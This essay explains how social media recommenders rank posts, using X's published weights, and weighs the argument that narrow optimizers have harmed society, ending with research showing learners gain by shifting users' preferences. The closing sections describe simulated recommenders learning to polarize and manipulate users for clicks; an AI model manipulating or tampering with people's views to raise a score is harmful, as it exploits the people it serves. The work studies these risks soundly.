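# Recommender systems as evidence that narrow optimizers can cause society-wide harm

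## How a recommender system decides what people see

A recommender system is software that picks and orders a few items for each user from a very large stock of posts, videos or products. Recommenders fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (Twitter until 2023), and they shape what people watch and buy on streaming and shopping sites. Each is a narrow system, meaning an AI built for one kind of task, however well it does that task. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people really want, treat social media recommenders as an early warning because, in their view, software with a measurable goal and no general intelligence has already harmed whole societies. Sceptics doubt that the harm is as large as this argument requires, or that the software caused it. Part of the dispute is about engineering, particularly what the software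 predicts and how far into the future it is trained to optimize.

A platform usually runs several recommenders side by side. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) describes one that chooses posts, one that suggests friends and one that places adverts. The feed of posts is the one people argue about, and outsiders can describe X's feed in the most detail because X is the only major network that has published parts of its ranking code. The first release, in March 2023, was partial, and according to Social Media Today the company never updated it as its owner, Elon Musk, had promised. X published a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported, and expanded it in May. On 13 August it added the working settings, which Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, called the main change in that release.

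### From a large stock to one feed

When someone opens the "For You" feed, the software first loads that person's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources, according to the documentation that X (2026) published with its code. Thunder, a store that holds recent posts in memory, supplies posts from followed accounts. For posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, a model called Phoenix turns the user's history into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and turns every post into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a rough measure of how well a post fits the user, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. This calculation takes little enough computing power to run on an enormous number of posts.

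Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted words. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, the system gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 after scoring and shows 35. It selects 15 extra because a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts comes after the ranking and may remove some.

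The step between gathering posts and selecting them takes the most computation. A second Phoenix model, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1, takes the user's history and one candidate post and estimates how likely the user is to take various actions. X's documentation from May lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, watching the video, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August version, some of them for quantities such as seconds of viewing. The model assesses each post independently of the other candidates.

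X also states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system. If angry posts do better than calm ones, it is because the ranking model has found a pattern in users' past behavior, not because an engineer wrote a rule favoring them.

The app then records what the user does, including scrolling past a post, and engineers use those records to train the next version of the model. How quickly this happens varies. *Monolith* (2022), by Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, describes a system that feeds new responses into the live model within minutes. A user's behaviour depends partly on what the feed contained. Knott and colleagues point out that what a recommender learns about a user therefore depends partly on what it learned earlier. The recommender also gets no direct evidence about posts it never showed.

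### The score

A list of probabilities does not yet give an order. To get one, the software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

The model estimates the probabilities, which differ for every pair of user and post. The company sets the weights, mostly using the same ones for everybody, and gives positive weights to actions it welcomes and negative weights to actions such as muting or reporting.

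Take two posts and one user. Post A is a photograph of a friend's new dog. The model gives a 20% chance that the user will like it and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B is a provocative question about politics, with a 6% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Suppose that a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, and ignore everything else. Then:

- Post A scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15.
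- Post B scores 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.13.

The dog post, post A, ranks first. If the weight on replies is raised to 13.5 and the predictions stay the same, post A scores 0.235 and post B, the political question, scores 0.30, so post B moves to the top. The order flips once the reply weight passes 7. The user, the posts and the accuracy of the model's predictions are all unchanged.

Both reply weights in the example are real. Twitter used 13.5 for a while in 2023, and X used 5 in August 2026. The table lists the published weights that can be compared. The 2023 figures come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The August 2026 figures come from *X published the real rules of reach* by the agency Foreground Digital (2026), which copied them from the code. The last column comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, written after 24 November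 2026 by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. A dash means the source gives no comparable figure.

| Action | 2023, after an early update | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 | – |
| Copying the link | – | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Click | – | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
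| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | – | −234.0 | −234.0 |

The first figures of 2023 gave even more weight to conversation. NYU CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, interpreted them to mean that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original post's author answered was worth 75.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), which spread after the August release, is therefore a misreading. According to a code comment reported by Foreground Digital, a weight reflects how rare an action is as well as how much X values it. Reports are very rare, so without a huge weight the predicted chance of one would barely affect the score. With that weight, a 1-in-2,000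 predicted chance of a report would lower post B's score by 0.117, nearly all of the 0.13 it earned at the lower reply weight.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that follow the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25% for later posts. Posts from strangers keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts. Another step gives up some score to make the top posts more varied. For original posts by people who follow the user back, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20. Finally, the software that places adverts can reorder posts to put inoffensive material beside them.

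Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reviewed the first release for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023. He found a standard algorithm for predicting engagement, like those most big platforms use. (Engagement means measurable activity such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time.) He was pleased that the formula seemed to leave out dwell time, the seconds a user pauses over a post, because people pause over trashy material they would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula includes it. Each predicted second adds 0.004 to a post's score, so a little over two minutes of predicted viewing time adds as much as a like predicted with certainty. The term is small, but it raises a post's score for attention the user may not have wanted to give.

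Published code is limited as evidence. Narayanan stressed that the patterns that decide a ranking are in the trained models and the data behind them, and Twitter released neither, citing privacy. Outsiders therefore couldn't check why a particular post had reached a particular person. X's May 2026 release partly addressed this, but it included only a small pre-trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run. Researchers who spoke to Engadget for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) had said that the January code did not offer the kind of transparency they could use. The August weights address part of that complaint by showing what the ranking favours, but experiments are still needed to determine the effect on users.

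### Next click, exploration and the long run

The system described so far is a predictor. The model estimates how the user will respond to each post, the formula converts those estimates into a score, and the system shows the posts with the highest scores. It is myopic because training rewards only accurate predictions of the user's next response. The score doesn't account for whether the user comes back tomorrow or likes different things next month, unless one of the weighted actions happens to be a proxy for these outcomes.

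A recommender that relies only on prediction keeps choosing posts that already look good, so it never learns about posts on which it has little data. A bandit algorithm also explores, by keeping a range of plausible payoffs for each option and sometimes trying an option because its range is wide. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, and the problem of choosing which machine to play when the odds are unknown. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li and colleagues, 2010) tested a bandit on logs from Yahoo's front page and found that it drew 12.5% more clicks than one that ignored differences between users. X's code can explore in a modest way, by lifting one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed to see how people respond. The August code also includes a true bandit for choosing that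 post, which draws at random from each candidate's plausible like rates, but it is switched off by default.

A bandit learns more than a predictor, but it still treats each choice as a separate gamble. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. It trains a system to choose actions that maximize a total over many steps:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose one video keeps a user watching for three minutes before they leave, while another keeps them for two minutes and leads to two more at the next step. A myopic system picks the first. A long-horizon system with γ at 0.9 picks the second, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 minutes. Long-horizon training can reward a recommendation for any effect it has on later behaviour, including effects that come from changing the user's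 tastes.

YouTube is the best-documented user of reinforcement learning in a large feed. Google's *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen et al., 2019) describes a production system at YouTube that chose among millions of videos and learned from rewards added up over several hours. *SlateQ* (Ie et al., 2019) reports a live test on YouTube of a method that estimates the long-term value of a whole set of recommendations. Engagement rose compared with a baseline that considered only immediate rewards. *Horizon* (Gauci et al., 2018) describes how Facebook used reinforcement learning for a narrower job, deciding which notifications to send. These papers show that the technique works at scale and that companies have deployed it, but they are several years old and don't show how much of any current feed depends on it. X's published formula, for example, doesn't include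 a long-run total of rewards.

The best-documented ranking system does not plan a user's future, as feeds are commonly thought to, though YouTube's may do so in part. Planning over a horizon of hours is also very different from planning to reshape someone's politics over years.

### The loop that engineers run

Engineers, rather than the ranking model, choose the weights, largely through A/B tests. They randomly assign users to two groups, leave one group's feed unchanged, and give the other a variant, such as a new weight or model. After some days or weeks, they compare the groups. If the variant has raised the metrics the company cares about, they release it to everyone and start the next test from that version. Knott and colleagues describe this as the method social media companies use to develop and optimize their recommenders, and add that the companies mainly measure engagement.

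An optimizer is any system or process that searches for the actions that score highest on a given objective. By that definition, the testing routine, including the people who run it, is also an optimizer. It can select for effects that the ranking model has no term for. For example, a variant might make users return more often over a month by forming a habit or shifting their interests. The test will detect the increase, and the engineers may keep the variant without knowing why it did better.

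X's releases partly show this outer loop at work. By Mick's record, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and then −55.72. The first two steps are increases of exactly ten percent, which suggests that people were adjusting the weight by hand. The order of a feed depends on the ratios between weights, and the weight on a like rose too. One "not interested" equalled about 86 likes in August and about 79 in the newest version, so the penalty shrank relative to likes, though it grew relative to copied links, whose weight stayed at 20. Mick's reading of the series as a growing penalty for posts that bore people is therefore only half right. The public record does not show which test results, if any, lay behind the changes.

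People who post also respond to the weights. If the system rewards replies, some people will write posts designed to get them. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that push readers to reply, share or click, with a note that predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards its rank. Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on. This is a small example of a company noticing that its measure had drifted from what it wanted and adjusting the measure.

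The code also includes a tool for experiments. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it sorts every pairing of post and viewer into one of a hundred stable groups, so that X can withhold a chosen percentage and compare the results. The default percentage is zero. Outsiders can see the tool but not any results from it. Narayanan noted a similar gap in 2023, when the first release showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but only Twitter could know how much further those tweets spread as a result.

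### Scale

*Digital 2025*, a report by the research firm DataReportal, counted 5.24 billion active social media accounts at the start of 2025, including some duplicates, and estimated that the typical user spent 2 hours and 21 minutes a day on social media. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported in late 2025 that more than 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day. WhatsApp is mainly a messaging service, so not all of them were looking at a ranked feed.

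Public figures on the share of viewing that comes from recommendations are patchier. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's product chief, said in 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70% of watch time on the site, but the company has not published a comparable number recently. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg, ruling in the US government's antitrust case against Meta, found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. They spent much of the rest watching short videos that Meta's recommender had picked from accounts they did not follow.

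## The argument from recommenders to AI risk

Recommenders reach billions of people, and each one has a single narrow job. Writers on AI risk use them to challenge a common reassurance, that narrow AI can't do much damage outside its own task. Their argument has five premises:

1. Recommenders are narrow systems that optimize engagement better than any person could.
2. Engagement differs from what is good for users and for society.
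3. By pursuing engagement, recommenders change what people do and believe, on a large scale.
4. Those changes do serious harm across society.
5. The optimization causes the harm, which users, the content or the internet itself would not have produced anyway.

The conclusion is that keeping AI narrow does not by itself make it safe.

This conclusion denies a general rule, so one solid counterexample would establish it. Recommenders are that counterexample only if all five premises hold. For instance, the argument would fail if Americans would have grown just as hostile to each other without ranked feeds, even if that hostility is real and serious. The least disputed part is the gap between engagement and what is good for people. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan calls engagement a proxy for companies' longer-term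 goals and says that developers know its limits. Most of the disagreement is about the last three premises, which are claims about cause and effect in whole societies.

A modest version of the argument is only that a narrow system with the wrong objective and a huge audience could damage a society. Few people would deny this, and it would hold even if every study found that Facebook had harmed nobody. But this version uses recommenders as an illustration rather than as evidence, so it gives someone who thinks narrow AI is safe in practice little reason to reconsider. The five premises include the stronger claim that the harm has happened, and the best-known version of the argument is stronger still.

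### Russell's strong version

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, made this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He begins with a recommender designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it shows. Russell argues that it can get more clicks by making people more predictable than by learning what they like. He says people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the system learns to move users towards the extremes. The consequences he lists include a resurgence of fascism, the collapse of the social contract beneath the world's democracies, and possibly the end of NATO and the European Union. He calls this "not bad for a few lines of code" and asks readers to imagine what a truly intelligent algorithm could do.

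Russell sees social media as an early sign of the trouble with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an IEEE Spectrum extract adapted from the book, states his view that people can't specify objectives completely and correctly, and that a superhuman machine pursuing a faulty one could be catastrophic. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from human behaviour.

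Russell makes a claim about a mechanism as well as its results, and the results could occur without that mechanism. A feed could push people to extremes without any learned strategy for changing them, because extreme posts get more clicks from people as they already are. In an online discussion, *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one participant doubted that any deployed model could be said to have goals. Another suggested dropping the word "intention" and asking why training selects the model it does. This participant guessed that even if extreme political content did not make people's views more predictable, training would still select a model that showed as much of it, since the content earns clicks in the short term too.

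If that guess is right, Russell's mechanism isn't needed to explain what the feed shows. The result might be much the same for the user, but the difference matters a lot for AI safety. A system that has found a way to change people is much closer to the machines Russell fears than one that gives people what they already want and changes them by accident. Which of these a recommender resembles depends partly on whether changing its users would help it meet its objective. Researchers have tried to answer that question with formal models.

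Russell has since repeated the claim in several forms. In autumn 2021 he told the Guardian that a machine need not be more intelligent than humans in all things to pose a serious risk, and that feeds show this "unfolding now" (Davis 2021, *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*). That December he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021). Computing's *Social media* reports that he said in the lectures that the algorithms had been more successful than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

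Russell is more careful elsewhere. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing a later talk, describes hundreds of small nudges a day that gradually alter people's beliefs, and says that Russell regards the effect as a by-product of design. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) warns that a machine might slowly shift what people want towards things that are easier to supply, much as culture and propaganda already fit people to existing power structures. This warning is easier to defend than the claim that a click-maximizing algorithm brought back fascism.

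Scott Alexander (2020), in *Book Review*, admired *Human Compatible* but objected to its discussion of present-day harms. He cited research finding that social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and studies in which YouTube's recommender did not tend to radicalize viewers, though he had heard that older versions were much worse. He thought a careful reader would notice that Russell knew most of the objections, but a less careful one would come away alarmed. He worried that AI safety researchers would lose credibility if they joined every panic about current technology. Claims about YouTube are easier to check today than forecasts about superintelligence, which makes the recommender example valuable but also calls for care in using it.

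### Other uses of the argument

Many writers use recommenders to make an abstract worry about AI concrete. A January 2020 article in Quanta Magazine opened with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary robot that turns the world into a paper clip factory, then said misaligned AI had become a problem far sooner than expected, with YouTube as the "most alarming example". The article's account of how recommendations grew more extreme relied heavily on one researcher, who watched Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube and was then recommended white supremacist videos. Her experience is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how often this happens or to whom.

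Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, used a related argument to press for changes in the technology industry. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which holds that people wait for technology to surpass human abilities and overlook the earlier point at which it overwhelms human weaknesses. By April 2026 Harris was warning about advanced AI in general. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said the industry's "race to the bottom" produces technologies faster than people can learn to govern them.

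The Center also keeps a Ledger of Harms, a list of studies on the damage done by digital technology. Eevee (2020), in *How strong is the evidence of unaligned AI systems causing harm?*, pointed out that the ledger's submission form asks for studies that could help someone build a more humane product. Studies that find no harm are unlikely to be included, so readers can infer little about the balance of the evidence from the length of the list.

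Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has since used this example to explain what alignment means. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that social media feeds "are an example of misaligned AI" because they exploit something in the brain that overrides people's long-term preferences. Less than four months later, OpenAI launched its own social media app, Sora, while expressing concern about "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation", as O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'*.

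Altman's version is much narrower than Russell's. It concerns people who keep scrolling when they would rather stop, and does not cover democracy. Evidence of compulsive use could therefore support Altman's version without supporting Russell's.

### Vendrov and Nixon's correction

Vendrov and Nixon wrote *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) to persuade some effective altruists to work on recommenders. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Their main reason was that the work would probably help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can. Both kinds of system have to learn what people want from limited feedback and withstand hostile attempts to manipulate them. With recommenders, researchers could test ideas on systems that billions of people already use and quickly find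 out what worked. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders might solve between 1% and 10% of the problem of aligning AGI.

They also estimated the direct harm. From figures for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, they estimated that people spent roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on the big services, or 100 million years of use every year. They assumed that a well-aligned recommender would improve the experience by 1%, which gave a loss of a million years of healthy life annually. They called the 1% conservative, and the whole result scales with it. Ivan Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

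The introduction was less guarded, saying that optimizing for engagement had produced extremely addictive software that harmed relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalized people politically. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, checked the four links behind these claims and described what he found in a comment. Two were news articles, which he ignores on principle. The third was a paper about what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and if anything it dealt with how people use the site to maintain relationships. The fourth did report that phones reduce cognitive capacity, but Shah asked why anyone should blame recommenders when the cause could just as easily be email. He was not convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem.

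One of the authors replied that he had come to the same view of the evidence over the past year and should have made his uncertainty clearer. A note added to the essay on 18 October 2021 conceded that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", but said the main argument did not strongly depend on it. This is fair for the essay, because research on a harmless recommender could still teach something about AGI. But the argument from recommenders to AI risk does depend on the harm being real.

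Shah didn't accept the practical argument either. He said that anyone who mainly cares about AGI should work on AGI, and that a well-meant change to a recommender could easily do harm if it wasn't aimed at a definite problem. His example was a feed that users can instruct in ordinary language. People might ask it for proof that the other side is terrible, which would increase polarization. An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender was puzzled by the discussion. He didn't know what measuring a recommender's alignment would mean, and was certain that people preferred Netflix's suggestions to random ones. Another commenter disagreed about YouTube, and had tried to turn off its recommendations because they took up too much time.

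Shah's doubts go beyond the four links. He thinks that when billions of very different people use a technology, its effects are too complicated to work out by reasoning alone, and that even mediocre data should outweigh a plausible theory. He thinks companies' heavy investment in keeping people on their platforms is reason enough to take the hypothesis of harm seriously, but not to believe it. He is also wary of deferring to researchers who study recommenders and see a problem, because as far as he can tell they entered the field because of the same poor arguments. When companies change their products after a public outcry, he thinks this shows that the outcry worked, whether or not the problem was serious. He was also unimpressed by Harris's answer when an interviewer brought up WhatsApp, which has bad outcomes without a recommender.

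This is a case for suspending judgment, and it counts as much against confident claims that feeds are harmless as against Russell. One objection is that a risk to so many people calls for precaution before there is proof. Shah replies that gathering more information is also an option, and usually the best one. He suggested ordinary methods, including randomized trials. Researchers have since run several large trials on feeds, so we can't assume that his verdict from around 2021 still holds.

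### In what sense a feed is superhuman

The premise that recommenders outdo any person at optimizing engagement is partly true, because they are far faster and handle far more data. Narayanan calculated that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of what they are shown, leaves a record covering over half a million videos. No human editor could study one such record properly, let alone do so for a billion people and choose new videos each time one of them opened the app.

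Recommenders are less impressive at predicting what individual users will do. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the recommender picks for them, and even on TikTok the figure was only a little over 5% when Narayanan wrote in March 2023. He attributes the low rates to how hard people are to predict. A low rate doesn't mean that the forecasts are bad, since a forecaster who gives rain a 1% chance is accurate if it rains on one in a hundred such days. But it does suggest that the software can't reliably pick a post that a particular person will engage with at a particular moment. A close friend might well choose better for one user. Newer rankers, such as the one X adapted from a language model, may have improved on the 2023 figures.

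But small advantages add up over a large population. Narayanan finds recommenders accurate in aggregate, both at spotting posts that will go viral and at matching obscure material to the few people who want it. He also says small differences compound, so a post that is 10% more engaging than another by the same author may get a hundred times the reach. He believes recommenders are most powerful, and sometimes dangerous, in aggregate. A feed that barely sways an individual reader could still have a large effect on what authors write and what a whole country talks about.

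"Superhuman" is least accurate as a description of how well recommenders understand people. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but Narayanan says that their expertise goes into the design of the apps, while the ranking software mostly looks for patterns in behaviour and has no common sense. His example is adverts that show earwax or toenail fungus. If one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the advertising software records a success and doesn't count the people who left the page in disgust. Altman wrote that feeds "clearly understand your short-term preferences", which is true only if understanding means prediction. Russell himself told his Reith audience that the algorithms "are not very intelligent" and don't know that humans exist. X's ranker, the best documented, doesn't plan ahead either.

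Whether a recommender is superhuman depends on the task. Russell argues that a single scale of intelligence doesn't apply to AI, since a search engine has excellent memory but can't plan, and a chess program is the opposite. A recommender is far better than any person at sorting and at learning from enormous numbers of small reactions, but far worse than a child at telling what a post is about or why somebody paused over it.

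The feed's speed and reach are enough for the modest argument. As the Center for Humane Technology's remark about human weaknesses implies, software can keep people awake past midnight without outthinking them, by finding through trial and error the videos they have trouble turning off. Russell's strong version requires more. To make users more predictable on purpose, a system would have to predict how what it shows today will affect a person's tastes after weeks of nudging, which is much harder than predicting the next click. Trial and error across millions of people might produce such a strategy without any forecasting, but the feed's speed and reach don't show that it has.

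### Other things that optimize

The word "optimizer" covers too much. Russell points out that AI is not the only field that pursues fixed objectives. Control theorists minimize cost functions, for example, and economists maximize welfare. The related term "agent", meaning something that perceives and acts, can include corporations, nations and thermostats.

Executives at a television network that sets its schedule by ratings might try a quiz show on Thursday evenings, then keep or drop it based on the audience figures. They are searching for the schedule that scores best on a proxy, so the network is an optimizer, and it is narrow in the everyday sense of having one job. It is a much weaker optimizer than a feed because it can test only a handful of changes a season and has to give every viewer the same programmes. The executives also know what the shows are about and can refuse to broadcast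 something that would rate well.

A cigarette recipe is a harder case. Suppose a tobacco company varies the nicotine and flavouring and keeps whatever sells best. Nobody there needs to know anything about addiction, because a more addictive cigarette brings smokers back, sales rise, and the company adopts the recipe. Pursuing a proxy does enormous harm across society in this case, even though the feedback is slow, every customer gets the same product, and no AI is involved.

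A sceptic can accept every premise about harm and still conclude that recommenders are one more example of businesses selling what people find hard to resist. A supporter can answer that this makes matters worse, because if a crude search over product recipes can do so much damage, a fast search tailored to each person could do more. That is a good answer, but it changes what needs to be proved. Cigarettes already show that an optimizer can be dangerous without being intelligent. To provide new evidence about AI, recommenders would have to do more damage than people would do by chasing the same numbers by hand, as a newspaper editor does when picking headlines for clicks.

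It is also unclear where the narrow system ends, since the engineers who test and adjust a feed are part of the search and are not narrow systems. They have a commercial reason to keep searching. Companies tune their feeds for longer sessions and more frequent visits because they can sell that attention to advertisers, according to another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In his Reith Lectures, Russell joked that simple algorithms can't protect themselves but "fortunately they have corporations for that". But if a feed does lasting harm only because capable people at a company maintain and defend it, his example is weaker evidence about what narrow software would do alone.

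A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, falls outside the definition because it applies a fixed rule rather than searching for an order that will produce a result. The newest post comes first however readers react. The feed is still an algorithm, as both Narayanan and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London whom Computing interviewed, insist, and one could even say that it maximizes newness.

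A chronological feed still has side effects. It favours people who post constantly over those who post less often and more thoughtfully, and Narayanan notes that accounts with many followers still tend to gain more reach. An experiment that replaces a ranked feed with a chronological one therefore compares an optimizer with another algorithm that has its own biases. If people's politics or moods are the same under both, that is evidence against blaming the optimization, but social media may still do harm in some other way.

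## Whether a recommender gains by changing its users

Russell's strong version of the argument depends on a system earning more clicks by changing what people want than by finding out what they like. A recommender causes a preference shift when its choices change what a user wants. Most recommenders probably cause some, since people pick up tastes from what they see. For the strong version to hold, these shifts must also raise the system's score, and training must be able to detect that they do.

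### A two-state example

Suppose a recommender can show either of two items. Users click on the neutral item half the time. They click on the other item, the hook, only 30% of the time, but seeing it changes them so that they click on 90% of whatever comes next. The hook could be the slow first episode of a gripping serial or a video that introduces a conspiracy theory, and the arithmetic would be the same.

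A myopic system never shows the hook, because the hook brings in 0.3 clicks on average and a neutral item brings in 0.5. A long-horizon system also counts later clicks. Over two steps, neutral items bring in an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks, while the hook and the item after it bring in 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. The difference grows by 0.4 clicks at every step after that.

People don't usually change so easily. If the hook works on one user in ten and leaves the rest as they were, showing it once at the start of n steps brings in

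0.3 + (n − 1) × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.54n − 0.24

clicks, against 0.5n for neutral items alone. The totals are equal at six steps, and the hook wins from the seventh. In general it costs 0.2 clicks at once and returns 0.4p at each later step, where p is the chance that it works. At one in a hundred, a single hook needs more than 51 steps to pay.

A system that can try again does much better. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of changing the user and there are thirty steps, the best policy is to keep showing the hook until it works or only six steps remain. This gets about 21 clicks, versus 15 from neutral items, and changes about 92% of users. The calculation favours the hook by assuming that each attempt is independent, that users never change back, and that nobody leaves after a long run of dull hooks.

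The example also shows that Russell is imprecise when he says the system makes users more predictable. A system that counts clicks gains from users who click more, and someone who ignores 98% of what they see is very predictable but produces almost no clicks. Predictability itself raises the score only when the score measures forecast accuracy, as it does in the training of X's ranking model.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, analyse a similar case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy video but loves the later ones, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third step. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of such problems, a system with a long enough horizon always gains by changing the user if the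 user's average reward afterwards is higher than any policy could achieve without the change.

Myopic training is not always safe, as the same paper shows with the example of clickbait, which wins the next click but gradually destroys the user's trust. A myopic system keeps serving clickbait, while a long-horizon system would account for the lost trust and stop. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons, though lengthening the horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another.

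### Incentives that training can hide

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how reliably myopic training keeps a system from acting on incentives to change its own inputs. They call a change in inputs that an algorithm's own behaviour causes "auto-induced distributional shift". A recommender can cause one by changing people's interests or by driving some people away, which changes the audience. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

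The paper distinguishes between whether an incentive is present and whether training reveals it to the learner. In the two-state example, the incentive to show the hook is present under either kind of training, because the hook would raise total clicks, but myopic training hides it from the learner.

Krueger and his co-authors built very small tests to find out when learners act on hidden incentives. In one, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. By cooperating, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should therefore defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although each one's own training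 still ignored the future. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes failed the test even without population-based training. When set to ignore future rewards, it still kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

A platform's A/B tests also form an outer loop. The analogy with the experiment is loose, because A/B tests compare far fewer variants and people look at the results before choosing. But the experiment shows how selecting among models can favour long-run effects even when each model is entirely myopic.

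The same paper includes a toy news recommender, in which showing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike their recommendations visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it produced more drift when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was below that. The researchers also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects on the environment. This worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender.

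The researchers in this experiment built drift into the simulated readers, so drift was certain. They found that changing the training method can increase the drift without any change in the stated objective.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering as "learnable" if a system can affect a user's opinions and would earn more reward by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

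*Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* raises the question of whether training would select the same model if extreme content didn't change anyone. The second definition makes this question precise. Researchers can remove the effect and retrain the system in a simulation, but platforms can't do this with real people.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning system recommends thirty political articles to a user, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each time the system recommends an article from the other side, partisan users become more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a ceiling of 75%. The researchers took this effect, in simplified form, from studies of polarization on social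 media.

The system learned a three-stage strategy for partisan users. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half, by which time these users had become more partisan, it recommended left-wing articles. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It recommended centrist articles throughout to centrists, whose opinions it could not change. The system also used this strategy on types of partisan that were not included in its training.

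The learning algorithm discovered the hook from the two-state example by trial and error. This is the clearest demonstration that an ordinary learning algorithm can find Russell's mechanism when it exists, although the content that polarizes people here comes from the opposing side.

The size of the advantage is less clear. A crude policy that picked sources at random for the first ten steps, then stuck with whichever had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept settling on tampering even though a safer policy was nearly as good. Tampering may have gained very little, but this comparison can't show how much, because about three of the crude policy's ten random articles came from the opposing side, which polarized its users a little too.

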